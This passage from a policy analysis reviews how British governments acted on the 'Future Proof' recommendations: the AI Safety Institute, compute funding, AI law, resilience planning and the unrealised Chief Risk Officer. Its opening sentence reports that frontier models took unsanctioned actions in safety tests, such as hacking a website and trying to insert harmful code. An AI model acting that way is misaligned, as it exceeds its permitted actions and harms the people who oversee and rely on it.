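In the summer of 2026 the institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken "unsanctioned" actions during safety tests, including hacking a website and trying to insert harmful code into software, according to The Straits Times. Officials in 2021 had no means of discovering such behaviour for themselves. By the time of the report, Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, had decided to disband the technology department, which had housed the institute.

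The institute depends on companies for access to their models. The companies agreed at Bletchley to let governments test the models, but no British law requires them to. A company that disliked the results could withdraw, so the institute has an incentive to stay on good terms with the firms it examines.

The institute also succeeded in hiring more than 100 technical staff, partly by paying well above normal civil service rates. A £1.5 million fellowship would have had difficulty overcoming the obstacle of low civil service pay. Ord and colleagues had also wanted experts in Parliament and in permanent posts at departments such as the Home Office. Ministers have not created the full scheme, and most of the new expertise is in one organisation.

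### Computing and alignment research

The Future of Compute review reported in March 2023 and called for a national AI Research Resource. Ministers funded it that month, and by the Bletchley summit they had raised the budget to £300 million, more than eight times the £35 million a year that *Future Proof* had proposed. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025. Researchers can apply to use it for free, and the safety institute has priority.

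In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £500 million that its predecessor had promised for more AI computing, saying that nobody had budgeted for it. Five months later ministers promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. The expansion would provide more computing for safety research, but ministers justified it mostly as a way to increase economic growth and keep British science competitive. The researchers' safety argument is therefore a better explanation for the institute's priority access than for the size of the budget.

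In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on making advanced systems behave as their designers intend. The backers included Anthropic and the Canadian government's safety institute. ARIA, the research agency that *Future Proof* had suggested as a possible route, had already committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within safe limits. Many researchers doubt that anyone can describe the world precisely enough for such proofs to mean much. But companies have little reason to fund long-term research of this kind, which was the original argument for public money.

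### Autonomous weapons and an AI law

In February 2024 the Ministry of Defence told the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems that it didn't intend to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. It kept its 2022 rule that people must be involved to a degree that suits the context. Diplomats at the United Nations have had to draft their own working description of the weapons they are discussing, with little British wording to draw on. On nuclear command, ministers repeated the 2022 promise without extending it. The most important international step was the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

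The 19 recommendations did not include a law on advanced AI, so the lack of one is not a failure to implement them. Sunak's government published its AI white paper in March 2023 and left existing regulators to oversee AI. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models, and that July the government committed in the King's Speech to seek "appropriate legislation". Ministers then talked of making the voluntary testing agreements binding and giving the institute more independence. Parliament had passed no law on advanced AI by October 2026.

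The bill probably stalled because ministers wanted investment from AI companies and, after January 2025, had to deal with an American president who opposed regulation. There was also a respectable argument for waiting, since a law written in 2024 might not have suited the systems of 2026. But the delay left the institute relying on goodwill while its tests were finding worse behaviour. In June 2024 CLTR urged the government to take a more modest step and set up a system for reporting AI incidents, like those in aviation and medicine.

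### ChatGPT, Bletchley and the earlier campaign

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the order of events suggests that it influenced government policy far more than any British report did. The AI strategy's promises on long-term safety had led to almost no public action in the previous fourteen months. In the year after ChatGPT's release, the government set up a taskforce, founded an institute and hosted a summit. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak in Downing Street, and days later hundreds of scientists and executives signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Ministers were hearing the warning from the people who built the technology, whose word carried more weight than CLTR's.

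ChatGPT alone can't explain why Britain called a summit on AI safety, because every government saw it and no other called one. Sunak had personal reasons to be interested in technology. Britain also had DeepMind, was looking for a role after leaving the European Union, and had an unusual number of people who had worked on AI safety for years.

When the taskforce began in April 2023, ministers talked about building British AI capabilities as much as about safety. Within months its staff were mainly studying dangerous AI capabilities, and this is the change that the earlier campaign most plausibly influenced. Officials who needed a plan quickly could draw on well-developed ideas and hire specialists who were ready to start. A reasonable guess is that the release of ChatGPT determined when the government acted and how much it spent, while FHI, CSER and their allies influenced what it spent the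 money on.

*Future Proof* itself is harder to connect to these decisions. It recommended monitoring, experts, computing and safety research in its AI chapter, and by 2025 the government was paying for all of them. But by 2023 many others, including AI companies and scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, were asking for the same things. The publicity around the summit had little effect on the more specific requests, such as the software safety authority and the definition of weapons, which only a small group was pressing ministers to adopt.

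### Resilience after the Framework

The UK Government's December 2023 update included versions of several measures the researchers had asked for. Officials would revise the NSRA as needed instead of on a fixed cycle. They tested whether the country had the capabilities that many different emergencies would require, such as managing large numbers of casualties. They also promised a standing programme of outside experts to challenge departments' scores. The Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, made the first annual resilience statement to Parliament the same day.

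Pandemic planning changed most. Officials were now preparing for diseases spread by any of five routes: air, touch, food or water, insects, and sex or blood. The 2023 National Risk Register had a worst case of 840,000 deaths from a respiratory pandemic, without tying it to influenza. In 2020 the researchers had proposed classifying diseases by how they behave, but their groups were different. Sir Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, is the more likely source of the five routes, because he had used them in public lectures before Covid-19.

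The most promising item for the researchers was the Catastrophic Impact Programme, in which officials would review how well prepared the government was for "the highest impact risks in the NSRA" and settle who was responsible for them. A year earlier the government had promised that every risk would have a clear owner, so by setting up the programme it was also admitting that responsibility for the worst risks was still unsettled.

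The programme covered only dangers already in the NSRA. Departments still discarded "highly unlikely variations" before writing scenarios, and the UK Government said it did not aim to capture every risk the country could face. The programme might therefore improve plans for a severe pandemic or a long national blackout without anyone considering a disaster that threatened humanity's survival. The impact scale also still had a maximum score of five.

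Officials treated AI as a chronic risk, their term for a problem that builds up over years, such as climate change, organised crime or resistance to antibiotics, and that can make sudden emergencies more likely or more serious. This partly answered the complaint about short time horizons, because the Cabinet Office was now looking at slow-moving dangers. Officials promised details in 2024 and published them in July 2025, in an analysis of 26 chronic risks. The category suits unemployment or disinformation caused by AI, but it is a poor fit for the scenario that worried Ord, in which control could be lost suddenly even though the technology develops gradually. The Cabinet Office had itself treated that scenario as closer to a catastrophic risk in 2021.

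In its *Response to the National Resilience Framework Implementation Update* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) welcomed much of this and wrote that several commitments largely reflected its own advice. It claimed, for example, to have argued for the planned survey of public attitudes to risk. That may well be true, but officials may also have been influenced by Covid-19, which they had just lived through, and by the Lords and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had also asked for outside challenge and better assessment.

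### Still no Chief Risk Officer

The UK Government described the Head of Resilience as someone who "guides best practice, encourages adherence to standards, and sets guidance". This description includes no power over departments. In 2022 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) hoped the post might grow into a Chief Risk Officer. A year later CLTR again asked outright for a Chief Risk Officer, along with a National Resilience Institute set up by law and reporting to Parliament.

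In July 2024 Baroness Hallett's Covid-19 Inquiry made the case again with much more authority, recommending an independent statutory body to advise ministers on preparedness for emergencies and assess the state of their plans. It also called for regular pandemic exercises and for red teams to challenge official thinking. The body would have done much of the work Ord had planned for his National Extreme Risks Institute, but it would have covered civil emergencies in general.

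The government replied in January 2025. It promised a full national pandemic exercise, which took place that autumn under the name Pegasus, and supported the use of red teams but did not announce a permanent one. Ministers did not agree to create the statutory body. Their underlying argument was that elected ministers must answer for the country's preparedness. That is true, but a body that only advised and criticised, like the Climate Change Committee, would take no decisions away from them.

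Pat McFadden, then the senior Cabinet Office minister, published the Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. He committed to continuously assessing the country's resilience and using the results to guide spending, which is close to the vulnerability assessment in *Future Proof*. The plan kept the system in which each department prepares for its own emergencies. It included neither a Chief Risk Officer nor an independent institute, and ministers do not appear to have created either since. The proposal has now failed under Conservative and Labour governments despite support from a Lords committee and a public inquiry, which suggests that ministers object to the idea rather than to the people who first proposed it.

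In December 2023 CLTR also asked for vulnerability scores for the sudden risks in the NSRA as well as for chronic ones, a system for scoring chronic risks over a longer period, and clearer responsibility for dangers that cross departments. These requests are easier to grant than a new office, and officials have moved some way towards meeting them.

Little changed on the remaining risk-management proposals. The Treasury kept its 3.5% discount rate after reviewing the Green Book in 2025. The government ran a national exercise in 2023 that simulated a countrywide power cut, and electricity network operators had until the end of 2026 to meet the restoration standard announced in 2021. In the 2023 Autumn Statement, ministers set aside up to £10 million over two years for research on risks to the economy and public finances, which is the closest match to the proposed research on long-term planning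 but much narrower.

World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. Britain had supported the idea from the start, but negotiators left the hardest question, how countries share pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines, for a later annex. The Bletchley summit led to further AI summits and a yearly scientific report chaired by Bengio. Governments did not create the proposed network of national risk officers or adopt the wider treaty on the future of humanity.

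### From the campaign into government

Jade Leung, who co-wrote the AI chapter of *Future Proof* while at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute, which does what her chapter had recommended. In 2025 Keir Starmer appointed her as his adviser on AI. Her experience at OpenAI was useful for testing the company's models, but it also gave officials reason to be careful about conflicts of interest.

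Matt Clifford, who had hosted the podcast discussion of *Future Proof*, became Sunak's representative in the preparations for Bletchley. He was never part of the campaign, but he already knew the researchers' arguments when he was choosing what the summit should discuss. He then wrote Labour's plan for using AI to promote growth and advised Starmer before Leung did. This later work had more to do with investment than with extinction.

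Nelson and Millett advised ministers through the Biosecurity Leadership Council. Markus Anderljung, another co-author, has worked in the Cabinet Office on secondment.

Their appointments show that ministers valued their expertise, but not that the government based its policy on *Future Proof*. Britain had few specialists in AI safety or engineered pandemics, so any government that took either subject seriously would have needed to hire from the same small group. The campaign's funders had helped pay for that group's training and early careers. Without that funding, the government might have had the same money to spend in 2023 but far fewer people who knew how to use it.
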